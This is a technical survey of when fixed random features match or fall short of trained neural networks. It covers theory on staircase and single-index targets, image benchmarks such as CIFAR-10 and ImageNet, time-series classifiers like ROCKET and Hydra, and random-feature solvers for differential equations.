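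Staircase functions are multi-index targets whose directions can be found one after another. An example is

x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃,

where each of the d inputs is 1 or −1 with equal probability. The average of the target times an input is 1 for x₁ and 0 for every other input, so gradient descent initially picks up only x₁. Some hidden units then respond mostly when x₁ = 1. Among those cases, the average of the target times x₂ is also 1, so x₂ becomes visible, and x₃ follows in the same way. The product x₁x₂x₃ alone has no such steps, because its average with every single input is zero. Emmanuel Abbe, Enric Boix-Adserà and Theodor Misiakiewicz call a general form of this structure the merged-staircase property. They showed that it is necessary, and nearly sufficient, for stochastic gradient descent to learn such functions efficiently with a two-layer network.

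The steps make no difference to a model with fixed features. With 100 inputs, there are 161,700 ways to choose the three in the last term, and the resulting products are orthogonal. By the counting argument of Kamath and colleagues, the model needs about 145,000 features to reach a squared error of 0.1, and a kernel method needs at least that many training examples.

Training doesn't overcome every limitation of random features. Abbe and colleagues found in experiments that encoder-only transformers, which process the whole input at once, tend to learn the lowest-degree function that fits the training data, as random feature models do. This tendency was weaker with very large learning rates and in networks with the 1/N scaling.

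### How one gradient step finds a direction

For a single-index target g(u·x), even one step of gradient descent on the hidden layer can reveal u. Suppose the output weights start out small, so that the initial predictions are close to zero. The step then adds to each wᵢ a multiple of

aᵢ · (1/n) Σⱼ yⱼ s′(wᵢ·xⱼ) xⱼ.

In high dimensions, replacing s′ with its average is a good approximation. This leaves the same vector for every unit, v = (1/n) Σⱼ yⱼxⱼ, multiplied by the unit's output weight. For Gaussian inputs, the expected value of v is u times the average slope of g. All hidden units therefore move along a line close to u, the one direction that matters.

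With 784 inputs, a random weight vector is typically about 88 degrees from u or its opposite. If the target is max(0, u·x), the average slope is 1/2, and v is about 24 degrees from u with 7,840 examples and about 8 degrees with 78,400.

Suppose 1,000 ReLU units start with random weights of length 1 and equal output weights, and the step, using 78,400 examples, adds a vector of length 3 along v to each unit's weights. The average of the units, divided by 3, is then close to max(0, u·x) with a rounded corner. By a rough calculation, the squared error is 3% of the neuron's variance. Without the step, reaching that accuracy takes well over 615,000 random features and as many examples.

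The benefit of a gradient step depends on its size. In *High-dimensional Asymptotics of Feature Learning*, Ba, Erdogdu and colleagues (2022) trained a network on a single-index target by taking one gradient step on the hidden layer and then fitting the output weights by ridge regression. They proved that a small step improves on the initial random features but can't beat the best linear model, because the nonlinear part of the features still behaves like noise.

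*Asymptotics of feature learning in two-layer networks after one gradient-step* (2024) exactly describes the effect of one large step when the number of examples, the number of hidden units and the input dimension grow in proportion. The updated features can approximate nonlinear functions along the gradient direction, including functions that aren't polynomials, while the initial features can only express linear functions. *A Theory of Non-Linear Feature Learning with One Gradient Step* (Moniri, Lee and colleagues, 2023) covers intermediate cases. It shows that a step of constant size learns only the linear part of the target, while a step that grows with the number of examples adds several polynomial features.

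One step of this kind also fails completely if the target is |u·x|, because its average slope is zero and v therefore contains no information about u. If there are several hidden directions, v gives only one combination of them, and the network needs more steps to separate them.

### Measuring the feature learning gap

Göring, London and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Feature Learning from Generalization in Neural Networks*, measure the benefit of learned features by what they call the feature learning gap:

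gap(n) = test error of the tangent kernel − test error of the trained network,

where both learn from the same n examples and the kernel comes from the same kind of network. A positive gap means that the trained network does better.

For fully connected networks on staircase and multi-index targets, a gap in error opened at about 1,000 examples, and beyond that the network's error was lower by orders of magnitude. In one staircase experiment, a four-layer network's test loss fell from 6.3 with 100 examples to 0.0000002 with 20,000. On CIFAR-10, by contrast, the tangent kernel of a Wide ResNet, a type of convolutional network, performed about as well as the network itself up to about 10,000 examples.

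This is weak evidence about a model with a few thousand random features, because the tangent kernel is exact and has the network's convolutional structure built in. But the CIFAR-10 result does show that changing the features helps little on these images without a lot of data.

Göring and colleagues also found that how much features change is a poor guide to how useful the changes are. They trained networks on correct labels and on randomly shuffled ones, which leave nothing general to learn. On CIFAR-10, the tangent kernel changed in a similar way in both cases. On the staircase functions, it changed more with correct labels once there were about 3,000 examples, but this difference vanished when they multiplied the network's output by 100, which they report had little effect on the test error. To show that a network outperforms a fixed kernel, one therefore has to compare their errors, not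 just show that the network's hidden layer has changed.

### When the inputs already favour the right directions

The difference between staircase functions and images has a plausible explanation. The lower bounds and the isotropic theory assume inputs that vary equally in all directions, so the inputs alone give no hint of which directions matter. Ghorbani, Mei and colleagues (2020), in *When Do Neural Networks Outperform Kernel Methods?*, studied inputs that do give such a hint. The target depends on d₀ signal directions, and the inputs have a variance of r² in each of these and 1 in each of the others. Kernel methods then behave as if the number of inputs were the effective dimension

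d_eff = max(d₀, d/r²).

Random feature models need well over d_eff^k examples, instead of d^k, to learn the degree-k part of the target. The same threshold applies to the number of random features when data are unlimited. The table gives these thresholds for 1,024 inputs and 16 signal directions, the case Ghorbani and colleagues simulated.

| Variance r² of the signal directions | Effective dimension | Threshold for degree 2 | Threshold for degree 4 |
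|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,024 | 1 million | 1.1 trillion |
| 8 | 128 | 16,000 | 270 million |
| 64 or more | 16 | 256 | 66,000 |

In the last row, a kernel method does about as well as it would if it were given the 16 signal directions. Random features benefit because w·x depends more on the directions in which x varies most. For a typical random w, the signal directions account for 1.6% of the variance of w·x at r² = 1 and half of it at r² = 64, even though the weights are just as random.

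A two-layer network whose hidden weights can be chosen freely doesn't need this help. Ghorbani and colleagues proved that the number of hidden units it needs depends on d₀ and not on r, although this theorem doesn't show that training finds the right weights. In their simulations, with a target of degree 4 and about a million examples, trained networks had lower errors than random features and tangent features, and their errors depended much less on r. Random features did better than tangent features with the same number of parameters. The theory also predicts this, since the threshold for degree 2 in the middle row of the table is 16,000 parameters for random features and 131,000 for tangent features.

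Ghorbani and colleagues acknowledge that the model is highly simplified, and the low-dimensional structure of real images is probably not a flat subspace. They therefore tested the model's main prediction on Fashion-MNIST, which has 60,000 small greyscale training images of clothing. In such images, most of the variance is in the low frequencies, meaning broad areas of light and dark, and the label also depends mostly on these. They compared a trained network with 4,096 hidden units to a random feature model with 321,126 features. Each feature has a separate output weight for each of the ten clothing classes, so both models have just over 3.2 million trained weights. On the original images, the trained network, the random feature model, the tangent model and the exact kernels were all about equally accurate.

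Ghorbani and colleagues then added noise to the high frequencies of both the training and the test images. This made the inputs more isotropic but left the low frequencies intact. The accuracy of random features, tangent features and exact kernels fell rapidly, while the trained network's accuracy fell much less.

They also tried the opposite change, replacing the low frequencies with random noise that had the same mean and covariance. The inputs still varied mostly in the same directions, but a learner had to rely on the weaker high frequencies to recognise the object. On both Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, the tangent kernels performed about as well as the trained networks on the original images, but fell further behind as noise replaced more of the frequencies.

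## How large is the gap in image recognition?

The best methods with fixed features come within about five percentage points of comparable trained networks on small images, but fall far behind on large, varied photographs. The methods that come closest use exact kernels or features copied from real images. Features drawn independently of the data do clearly worse.

### Results on CIFAR-10

CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images in ten classes, such as cats, ships and trucks, so random guessing gives an accuracy of 10%. Researchers often use data augmentation, which adds altered copies of the training images, such as mirrored or slightly shifted ones.

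In *Random Features for Compositional Kernels* (2017), Daniely, Frostig and colleagues tested a million random features drawn without using the data. Each feature multiplies a few input values from random positions that tend to be close together, and with enough features the model approximates the kernel of a convolutional network. In all nine convolutional designs they tested, a trained network of the same design was more accurate than the random features, by 3.3 to 5.3 percentage points. In a tenth design, without convolution, the random features were more accurate, at 60.0% compared with 55.1%.

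Features can also come from the images themselves. *Large Scale Kernel Learning using Block Coordinate Descent* (Tu, Roelofs and colleagues, 2016) used 512 random image patches to compute 4,096 features for each image. A linear model on these features misclassified 25.7% of the test images. Applying a Gaussian kernel to the same features cut the error to 16.4%.

Thiry, Belilovsky and colleagues (2021), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Patches in Deep Convolutional Kernels Methods*, used many more patches. They cut 6-by-6-pixel patches out of random training images and rescaled them so that every direction of variation counts equally, a step called whitening. At each position in a new image, the method marks the 40% of stored patches most similar to the pixels there. It then adds up each patch's marks over neighbouring positions, and a linear classifier learns from the totals.

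Other researchers used exact kernels. In *On Exact Computation with an Infinitely Wide Neural Net*, Arora, Du and colleagues (2019) found an efficient way to compute the neural tangent kernel of a convolutional network. In *Finite Versus Infinite Neural Networks*, Lee, Schoenholz and colleagues (2020) also computed the kernel of an infinitely wide network in which only the last layer learns, which is the exact kernel of a deep random feature model. In *Kernel Regression with Infinite-Width Neural Networks on Millions of Examples*, Adlam, Lee and colleagues (2023) spread such calculations over many processors to train on a million images, with twenty versions of each original.

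The table compares these results with those of trained networks. The rows up to 2023 give historical results. The last row shows two ordinary networks from 2026, a ResNet-20 and a plainer convolutional network, which Paquette and colleagues trained without augmentation. Both are well below the record accuracy, since large networks pretrained on other images had passed 99% by 2020.

| Year | Source | Kind of features | Number of features | Augmentation | Accuracy | Trained network |
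|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Tu and colleagues, linear model | Image patches | 4,096 | Tenfold | 74.3% | – |
| 2016 | Tu and colleagues, Gaussian kernel on top | Image patches | 4,096 before the kernel | Tenfold | 83.6% | – |
| 2017 | Daniely and colleagues | Drawn without the data | 1,000,000 | Crops, flips, colour changes | 72.9% | 77.1% |
| 2019 | Arora and colleagues | Exact tangent kernel | Infinite | None | 77.4% | 83.8% |
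| 2020 | Lee and colleagues | Exact random feature kernel | Infinite | Crops and flips | 84.8% | 86.7% |
| 2021 | Thiry and colleagues, noise for patches | Drawn without the data | 60,000 | Crops and flips | 78.6% | 89.1% (AlexNet) |
| 2021 | Thiry and colleagues | Image patches | 60,000 patches | Crops and flips | 86.9% | 89.1% (AlexNet) |
| 2023 | Adlam and colleagues | Exact kernel | Infinite | Twentyfold | 91.2% | 96.0% |
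| 2026 | Paquette and colleagues | – | – | None | – | 84% and 87% |

In the 2023 row, the kernel misclassifies 8.8% of the test images and the trained network 4.0%, so a difference of about five points means more than twice as many mistakes. A kernel from 2020 scored 89.8%, but the table leaves it out because its designers tuned it on the test images, as Lee and colleagues point out.

### Architecture does most of the work

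More of the accuracy comes from how the features are built than from training them. The next table shows this for three architectures that Lee and colleagues tested with augmentation.

| Architecture | Exact random feature kernel | Trained network |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 62.4% | 69.4% |
| Convolution without pooling | 73.2% | 85.6% |
| Convolution with pooling | 84.8% | 86.7% |

In a convolutional network, each hidden unit takes input from only a small patch of the image and applies the same weights at every position. Pooling then averages the results over the image, so an object's position matters little. Convolution and pooling together raise the kernel's accuracy by 22 points without any training of the hidden layers. Training those layers as well adds only 2 points. The benefit of pooling fits the theory of Mei and colleagues, in which averaging random features over shifts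 greatly reduces the number of examples needed.

Training helps most in the middle row, where it adds 12 points. A finite convolutional network without pooling can learn from shifted copies of the images that position doesn't matter. Lee and colleagues think this is why augmentation helps it so much. In the infinite-width kernel, sharing weights between positions doesn't affect the predictions unless there is also pooling.

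The results for fully connected networks are less clear-cut. Without augmentation, the exact kernels beat the trained networks, even after Lee and colleagues tried larger learning rates and weight penalties. The trained networks caught up only when Lee and colleagues averaged the predictions of several networks. This suggests that a single network loses accuracy to the randomness of its starting weights, which an exact kernel doesn't have. The fully connected network from 2026 fits this pattern, reaching about 58% compared with 59.7% for the kernel on whitened images.

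Lee and colleagues also found that the random feature kernel usually beat the tangent kernel, scoring 84.8% against 83.7% with pooling and augmentation. So adding a linearised version of hidden-layer training doesn't seem to help, and the advantage of trained networks must come from larger changes to their features.

Depth also helps trained networks much more than it helps kernels. Arora and colleagues compared convolutional networks of 3 to 21 layers, without pooling, with their tangent kernels. The trained networks' accuracy improved from 60.0% to 75.6%, while the kernels' stayed between 64% and 67%. The kernel was ahead with up to six layers and behind with eleven or more. With pooling, it was ahead only at three layers. A plausible reason is that an extra layer helps much more when the layers below it have already learned something useful.

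### Why real patches help

When Thiry and colleagues replaced patches copied from real images with random noise, accuracy fell about eight points, from 86.7% to 78.6%. (The 86.9% in the table comes from a variant with smoother marks.) Other kernel methods lost between 5 and 13 points when their features were built without the training images.

The patches needn't come from the same dataset, though. In a smaller model with 2,048 patches and 82.5% accuracy, using patches from ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, lowered accuracy by only 0.4 points. So the features probably help because they look like pieces of real photographs, whichever dataset they come from.

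More surprisingly, accuracy changed by only 0.1 points when Thiry and colleagues trained the 2,048 patches together with the classifier. In a model with one hidden layer, then, freezing the features can leave accuracy almost unchanged if they come from images. The model lacks further layers, and adding one trained hidden layer on top of the frozen patches raised accuracy to 88.5%, close to the 89.1% of AlexNet, a well-known trained network from 2012.

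Several of the other methods also use the training images, without labels, in preprocessing, although their random features don't depend on the data. Whitening the images raised the accuracy of the random feature kernel with pooling from 78.5% to 83.5% without augmentation, almost level with the ResNet-20 from 2026. Daniely and colleagues compute their million features from patches already compressed by principal component analysis.

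### What finite features lose against their kernel

Arora and colleagues measured how much accuracy finite features lose compared with the exact tangent kernel. They used two CIFAR-10 classes, airplanes and cars, so guessing gives 50%. The finite features were the tangent features of a single random network with 128 channels per layer, each with a different random filter. The figures for finite features are medians over ten draws.

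| Layers | Finite features, no pooling | Exact kernel, no pooling | Finite features, pooling | Exact kernel, pooling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 87.3% | 92.2% | 51.1% | 71.1% |
| 6 | 88.7% | 93.1% | 54.0% | 95.3% |
| 11 | 87.8% | 93.1% | 56.6% | 95.4% |
| 21 | 85.4% | 92.0% | 90.7% | 95.7% |

The finite features lose 4 to 7 points without pooling, but with pooling and 11 layers they lose 39 and do little better than guessing. The 11-layer network has about 1.3 million weights, each of which provides a feature, so a lack of features doesn't explain this loss. But all these features come from the same network, so they share its 128 random channels per layer. Averaging over 128 independent channels leaves a relative error of roughly 9%, and such errors can build up from layer to layer. Rudi and Rosasco's theorems, which show that fairly few features are enough, assume that each feature is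 drawn independently.

Pooling probably makes the results worse because the kernel then depends on very small differences. Lee and colleagues explain that pooling multiplies the ratio of the kernel's largest eigenvalue to its smallest by the number of pixels, which is 1,024 for CIFAR-10. Small random errors can therefore hide the weaker patterns. With more than about 10,000 examples, even rounding the kernel's entries to seven digits makes the predictions worse.

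This doesn't explain why the loss shrinks to 5 points at 21 layers, and Arora and colleagues offer no explanation. Their experiment shows that the loss can be huge, but it is a poor guide to the typical loss. Lee and colleagues saw a smaller loss on all ten classes. Their linearised network with pooling and 512 channels reached about 70%, less than either the exact kernel or the trained network. Part of that loss came from slow training, because even after ten million steps the model fitted less than 90% of its training images.

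Sampling from the data doesn't fully solve the problem. Adlam and colleagues tested several approximations to a convolutional kernel that need less computation, using 1.6 million images from CIFAR-5M. The best two, one of them a Nyström method, used up to 50,000 sampled training images, but their error was still much higher than the full kernel's.

For the simpler Gaussian kernel on patch features, Tu and colleagues compared random cosine features, drawn without using the data, to a Nyström method, which samples its features from the data. With many features, the random cosines had the lower error after five optimisation passes, but the Nyström method had the lower error after fifty.

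Exact kernels can require so much computation and memory that there is reason to accept some loss of accuracy. According to Adlam and colleagues, computing a Gaussian kernel for all of CIFAR-10 takes less than a minute on one graphics processor (GPU) and gives an error of around 40%. A good convolutional kernel lowers the error to about 10% but takes around 300 GPU-hours. For five million images, the kernel matrix alone fills about 100 terabytes.

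### ImageNet

ImageNet has about 1.2 million training images in 1,000 classes. Top-1 accuracy is the share of test images for which the model's first choice is correct, and top-5 accuracy is the share for which the correct class is among its first five choices.

In *Learning from Randomly Initialized Neural Network Features* (2022), Amid, Anil and colleagues built features from ResNet-18, an 18-layer convolutional network. Each feature is the single output of a separate ResNet-18 with its own random weights. The table compares these features with image patches. All its rows are historical.

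| Year | Source | Kind of features | Number of features | Augmentation | Top-1 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | Thiry and colleagues, linear classifier | Image patches | 2,048 patches | Crops and flips | 36.0% |
| 2021 | Thiry and colleagues, one trained hidden layer | Image patches | 2,048 patches | Crops and flips | 39.4% |
| 2022 | Amid and colleagues, linear classifier | Raw pixels | 150,000 | None reported | 3.4% |
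| 2022 | Amid and colleagues, linear classifier | Drawn without the data | 4,096 | None reported | 10.3% |
| 2022 | Amid and colleagues, linear classifier | Drawn without the data | 31,568 | None reported | 12.2% |
| 2022 | Amid and colleagues, small trained network | Drawn without the data | 31,568 | None reported | 15.2% |

A single trained ResNet-18 reaches about 70%, and the best networks, pretrained on much larger image collections, had passed 90% by 2022. Classifying images from 4,096 outputs of the random ResNets is three times as accurate as classifying them from 150,000 raw pixel values, so the random networks capture something useful, but they are still far less accurate than a trained network.

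Using nearly eight times as many features raised the accuracy by only 1.9 points. If that pace continued, reaching 20% would take more than a hundred million features. The features also take a lot of computation to use, because classifying one image with 31,568 of them means running 31,568 networks, while the trained ResNet-18 runs once.

ResNet-18 may not be the best source of random features. On CIFAR-10, Amid and colleagues got better results from a small network with two convolutional layers than from any ResNet, and making a fully connected random network deeper didn't improve its features. Thiry and colleagues cite an earlier result of 18.9% on ImageNet for a random convolutional network with nine layers, which is better than 12.2% but only about half of what patches achieve.

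The patch method used images of 128 by 128 pixels for the linear result and 64 by 64 for the other result, instead of the usual 224 by 224. The lower resolution explains only a small part of the gap, because standard trained networks lose 5 to 10 points at 64 by 64.

Depth seems to matter more. At that resolution, a linear classifier on frozen patches reached 54.3% top-5 accuracy on ImageNet. Trained convolutional networks with one and two layers reached only 26% and 44%, even with full-resolution images. The patches reached 62.1% with a trained hidden layer on top, and BagNet, a trained 50-layer network that also uses only small patches, reached 70.0%.

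### Harder images and more data

The gap can widen on new test images even when the classes stay the same. CIFAR-10.1 is a newer set of test images for the ten CIFAR-10 classes, and most models are less accurate on it. The accuracy of Adlam and colleagues' best kernel fell from 91.2% on the original test set to 79.4% on the new one. The comparable trained network's accuracy fell less, from 96.0% to 89.8%, so the gap grew from about 5 percentage points to about 10.

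But harder datasets don't always favour trained networks. Tiny ImageNet has 200 of the ImageNet classes, with 500 training images each at 64 by 64 pixels. The exact convolutional kernel reached 44.7% accuracy, compared with 43.1% for a trained ResNet-18 and 45.4% for a newer trained network, all without augmentation. With so few images per class, the trained networks may not have had enough data to learn better features. This would fit what Göring and colleagues found with small samples of CIFAR-10.

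A large dataset does not guarantee a gap either. After training on 1.6 million images from CIFAR-5M, the kernel scored 89.1% on the CIFAR-10 test set, and a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-5M scored 89.0%. But a generator trained on CIFAR-10 produced the CIFAR-5M images, so they add less variety than millions of new photographs would.

The full ImageNet would be a better test, but an exact convolutional kernel with pooling requires too much computation at the usual resolution. Each comparison of two images takes 2,401 times as much computation as on CIFAR-10, and there are about 400 times as many pairs. The kernel takes 300 GPU-hours for CIFAR-10, so it would take nearly 300 million for ImageNet. The fitting step would also be a hundred times larger because ImageNet has 1,000 classes instead of ten. Adlam and colleagues used Tiny ImageNet as a first step instead.

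## On which tasks do random features match or beat trained networks?

Features drawn without looking at the data perform much worse than trained networks on images. They do much better at classifying time series such as heartbeats or motion sensor readings, where they have matched trained networks on small datasets, but they compare less well as datasets grow. They have also solved some differential equations far more accurately than networks trained by gradient descent, though this depends heavily on the distribution the features are drawn from.

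### How ROCKET classifies a time series

In *ROCKET*, Dempster, Petitjean and Webb (2019) classify a series with 10,000 random filters. A filter is a short list of weights that slides along the series. For each filter, the method draws the following at random:

- The number of weights, which is 7, 9 or 11.
- The weights, from a standard Gaussian. The method then subtracts their average, so adding a constant to the series makes no difference except where zeros pad its ends.
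- A bias between −1 and 1.
- The dilation, which is the spacing of the measurements that the filter reads. With nine weights and a dilation of 4, it reads every fourth measurement and spans 33 of them. The draw favours small dilations, but the largest let a filter span nearly the whole series.
- Whether to pad the ends of the series with zeros, which lets the filter respond to patterns at the edges.

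At each position, the filter multiplies the measurements it covers by its weights, adds up the products and adds the bias. ROCKET keeps only the largest result and the share of results that are positive.

A filter shortened to the weights −1, 2 and −1, with a bias of −0.5, gives six results on the series 0, 0, 3, 0, 0, 0, 3, 0. They are −3.5, 5.5, −3.5, −0.5, −3.5 and 5.5, so the largest is 5.5 and a third are positive. Without the second spike, the largest is still 5.5, but only a sixth are positive. The maximum shows that a spike occurs somewhere, and the share of positive results shows how common spikes are.

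The 10,000 filters give 20,000 features per series. A ridge regression for each class then fits the output weights, with λ chosen by cross-validation, and nothing else is fitted to the data. For very large datasets, logistic regression replaces ridge regression.

Dempster and colleagues varied each part of the design. Using the share of positive results raised accuracy more than any other choice, and dilation was also important. The distribution of the weights mattered little; drawing them from −1, 0 and 1 worked about as well as drawing them from a Gaussian. Using 100,000 filters instead of 10,000 made no significant difference.

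ROCKET's designers tested it on 85 datasets from the UCR archive, the standard collection for time series classification. Its average rank was slightly better than that of InceptionTime, an ensemble of five trained convolutional networks, but the difference was not statistically significant. ROCKET took 1 hour and 50 minutes of processor time for all the datasets, while InceptionTime took more than six days on GPUs. However, the designers had tuned ROCKET on 40 of the datasets. On the other 45, TS-CHIEF, an ensemble of decision trees, ranked first, though again the difference was not significant.

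ROCKET's accuracy seems to come from using many different filters at many scales and summarising their results well, rather than from randomness. In *HYDRA*, Dempster, Schmidt and Webb (2022) report that MINIROCKET, the method whose features Omidi and colleagues pruned, reaches essentially the same accuracy with a fixed set of 84 non-random filters.

Their own method, Hydra, goes back to random filters but arranges them in groups of eight. At each position in the series, Hydra finds which filter in each group matches best and which matches worst, then counts how often each filter is the best or the worst match. These counts are the features, and again only a linear classifier is trained.

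### Random weights against pretrained weights

The newest competitors are time-series foundation models. These networks are pretrained on large collections of unlabelled series, and other people can then use them to extract features from their own data. Sungu Isiacik and Ifrim (2026), in *Random Initialization as a Baseline for Time Series Foundation Models*, tested how much of the models' accuracy comes from pretraining.

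They took seven such models and made five copies of each with random weights. They froze all the networks, used them to extract features from up to 27 multivariate time-series datasets in the UEA archive, and trained four kinds of classifier on the features. A frozen network with random weights and a linear classifier on top is a random feature model with many layers.

Across 183 comparisons between a pretrained model and its random copies on the same dataset, pretraining raised accuracy by an average of 2.58 percentage points, from 66.4% to 68.9%. The pretrained model was more accurate in 127 comparisons and less accurate in 53. The average gain per model ranged from 1.4 to 5.2 points. In a family of three models of different sizes, the largest gained no more than the smallest.

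Sungu Isiacik and Ifrim ran a significance test for each of the seven models and corrected for multiple comparisons. After the correction, only NuTime had a significant advantage over its random copies. The other six may still benefit from pretraining, since a gain of two points is hard to distinguish from chance with 26 or 27 datasets per model. A test on all 183 comparisons together was clearly significant, so pretraining probably has a real but small benefit.

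On the 24 datasets that every method could process, ROCKET averaged 75.4% accuracy, Hydra 75.2% and the best pretrained model, Mantis, 73.1%. Mantis with random weights averaged 70.2% on a nearly identical set of datasets. Replacing its random features with ROCKET's therefore gained about five points, while pretraining gained about three. The comparison slightly favours ROCKET, because the figures for the other networks are averages over four classifiers, some of which suited them less well.

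The test's larger limitation is that the pretrained networks stayed frozen. It doesn't show how accurate they would be after fine-tuning, which adjusts all their weights to the new task. Networks trained from scratch provide some indirect evidence. Saadatmand, Webb and colleagues (2026) compared 13 methods on all 30 UEA datasets in *A Simple State Space Model Excels at Multivariate Time Series Classification*. Two trained networks had slightly better average ranks than Quant, a method based on decision trees. In Sungu Isiacik and Ifrim's test, Quant averaged 75.2%, just below ROCKET's 75.4%. So full training may have a small advantage over random features even on this archive.

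### Larger datasets favour training

The median dataset has 217 examples in the UCR archive and 255 in the UEA archive, so ROCKET typically has nearly a hundred features per example. This is far beyond the interpolation threshold. A model that far beyond it, with a ridge penalty, can be expected to predict well, whereas a deep network has to learn its filters from the same few hundred examples.

Dempster, Foumani and colleagues (2025), in *Monash Scalable Time Series Evaluation Repository*, assembled MONSTER, 29 datasets with between 10,299 and 59 million series each, to see what happens with more data. The team, which included Angus Dempster and Geoffrey Webb, two of ROCKET's three designers, argues that the older archives favour methods whose predictions vary little from one training sample to another, and that such methods may not be the best when data are plentiful.

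One example is identifying crops from satellite readings of farmland. A network with one layer of random filters made fewer errors than a trained two-layer network when both had little data. With more data, the trained network made fewer errors.

The results on the full collection support the same conclusion. ROCKET wasn't tested, but Hydra misclassified 22.7% of the series on average, compared with 19.5% for ConvTran, a network that combines convolutions with a transformer. ConvTran was more accurate on 23 of the 29 datasets. Hydra beat a plain convolutional network, which misclassified 28.8%. Training on all 29 datasets took Hydra 48 minutes on one GPU, while ConvTran took more than five days.

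Saadatmand and colleagues later tested a compact trained network called MS4N on the same datasets. It is a state-space model, which updates a running summary of the series at each measurement. It has about 25,000 weights, and its average error was 18.7%, the lowest of the 15 methods they compared. The table lists the errors by type of data.

| Type of data | Datasets | Hydra (random filters) | ConvTran (trained) | MS4N (trained) |
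|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human movement | 7 | 17.9% | 17.2% | 18.7% |
| Brain activity (EEG) | 4 | 37.9% | 34.9% | 36.2% |
| Audio | 7 | 14.4% | 12.1% | 10.1% |
| Satellite readings | 7 | 23.8% | 15.1% | 17.9% |
| Hourly counts of people or cars | 2 | 41.8% | 26.6% | 28.1% |
| Earthquakes and driver alertness | 2 | 14.7% | 31.3% | 7.8% |

Random filters are still competitive with trained networks at recognising human movement, on datasets of 10,000 to 150,000 examples. ConvTran did badly in the last row because it misclassified nearly half of the earthquake recordings.

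Hydra did worst on the hourly counts. In one of these datasets, the task is to identify which of 82 places in Melbourne a day of pedestrian counts comes from. Hydra misclassified 38% of the days, while decision trees applied directly to the 24 raw counts misclassified 23%. This is probably because Hydra counts how often a pattern occurs but discards when it occurs. It therefore barely distinguishes a peak at eight in the morning from one at eight in the evening, although the hour may well be what separates an office district from a street of restaurants.

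Hydra may also be limited by its number of features, which depends on the length of the series but not on the number of training examples. The largest satellite dataset has about 47 million training examples, each a series of 24 measurements. Hydra has 2,048 features for series of this length, while Rudi and Rosasco's rule of √n log n would suggest about 120,000, ignoring constants. On this dataset, Hydra misclassified 8.1% of examples and ConvTran 3.7%. A random model with many more features might close some of this gap, so these tests don't isolate the effect of freezing the filters.

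### Solving differential equations by least squares

A differential equation relates an unknown function u to its rates of change. One example is −Δu + u = f, where Δu is the sum of the second derivatives of u in all coordinate directions. The function f and the values of u on the boundary of the region are known.

Random features suit this problem because their derivatives are easy to calculate. Suppose u is a weighted sum of random cosines, Σᵢ aᵢ cos(wᵢ·x + bᵢ). Applying −Δ multiplies each cosine by ‖wᵢ‖², so the equation becomes

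Σᵢ aᵢ (‖wᵢ‖² + 1) cos(wᵢ·x + bᵢ) = f(x).

At any point x, this is a linear equation in the output weights. One picks points inside the region and on its boundary, writes an equation for each, and solves them together by least squares. The method needs no measurements, and the values f(x) contain no noise.

The usual trained network for this is a physics-informed neural network. Its error function measures how badly the network violates the equation and the boundary values at the chosen points, and gradient descent adjusts all the weights to reduce this error.

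*Solving Partial Differential Equations with Random Feature Models* (Liao, 2025) compares random feature models with a trained network on the equation −Δu + u³ = f on a square, whose known solution combines slow and fast waves. The u³ term makes the problem nonlinear in the output weights, so a solver has to find them iteratively. Each random feature model had 1,000 features, and the trained network had two hidden layers of 64 units, or about 4,400 weights.

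| Model | How the weights were fitted | Mean squared error | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random features, weights with standard deviation 10 | Nonlinear least squares | 0.0000026 | 6.5 seconds |
| The same random features | Gradient descent, 1,000 steps | 0.000067 | 80 seconds |
| Random features, weights between −0.05 and 0.05 | Nonlinear least squares | 0.0054 | 9 seconds |
| Fully trained network | Gradient descent, 10,000 steps | 0.0135 | 169 seconds |

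The best random model's error was about 0.08% of the typical size of the solution, compared with 5.6% for the trained network. Part of the advantage comes from the solver. With identical features, least squares gave an error 26 times lower than gradient descent, in a twelfth of the time. The distribution of the random weights mattered even more, since drawing much smaller weights raised the error about 2,000-fold with the same kind of solver.

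Some other comparisons are less informative because the network had barely started to learn. On a second equation, Liao reports a squared error of 0.00000003 for random features and 0.245 for the network after 1,000 steps, while always predicting zero would give 0.25. Liao also compares random features only with other neural methods, so the tests don't show whether random features beat the standard numerical solvers that engineers use in two or three dimensions.

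Gradient descent is sometimes more accurate than least squares. On a linear equation that describes how a substance drifts and spreads, least squares took 0.2 seconds and gave an error of 0.034. Gradient descent on the same kind of random features took 14 seconds and gave an error of 0.0005, about the same as the trained network. Liao doesn't explain the difference. The features may have been nearly redundant, which would have led least squares to produce large, unstable weights without a penalty.

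Yang and Wang (2026), in *Adaptive-Distribution Randomized Neural Networks for PDEs*, isolated the effect of the random weights' distribution. They used a test problem whose solution varies slowly from left to right and five times as fast from bottom to top. Each run had 600 random features, and they changed only the ranges of the horizontal and vertical weights.

| Range of horizontal weights | Range of vertical weights | Relative error |
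|---|---|---|
| ±0.3 | ±5 | 0.00001 |
| ±0.8 | ±8 | 0.00000001 |
| ±1 | ±10 | 0.0000001 |
| ±3 | ±20 | 0.001 |

Every run took about 0.2 seconds, but the worst error was more than 80,000 times the best. Weights that are too small make the features too flat to follow the solution, and weights that are too large make the features oscillate too much. Someone who doesn't know roughly how fast the solution varies has to search for a good range, and any comparison with a trained network should include the time for that search. Yang and Wang propose automating the search by optimising only the ranges.

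### More dimensions

Part of the hope for neural solvers is that they will handle problems with many dimensions, where the grids that standard methods use grow exponentially with the dimension. A grid of a thousand points has about 32 along each side of a square, but fewer than three along each side of an eight-dimensional cube. Random features don't need a grid, but Liao's error bound still includes a term that grows with the largest gap between the chosen points. Adding points shrinks this term quickly only if the solution is very smooth.

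Liao tested one nonlinear equation in two, four and eight dimensions, with 500 random features fitted by nonlinear least squares.

| Dimensions | Squared error, random features | Squared error, trained network |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.00006 | 0.0053 |
| 4 | 0.00019 | 0.0043 |
| 8 | 0.00074 | 0.0099 |

Random features were more accurate each time, but their lead fell from a factor of about 80 to about 13. The problem also became harder than these figures suggest, because this solution varies less in higher dimensions. The random features' error rose from about 0.03% to 1.7% of the solution's variance.

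Liao concludes that the method doesn't suffer from the curse of dimensionality, but the evidence is weak because the solution in all three cases is exp(−(x₁ + … + x_d)/d), which is very smooth and changes only along one direction. Random feature theory already suggests that such a target is easy if the modeler draws suitable frequencies, and that targets that vary quickly in many directions are not easy.

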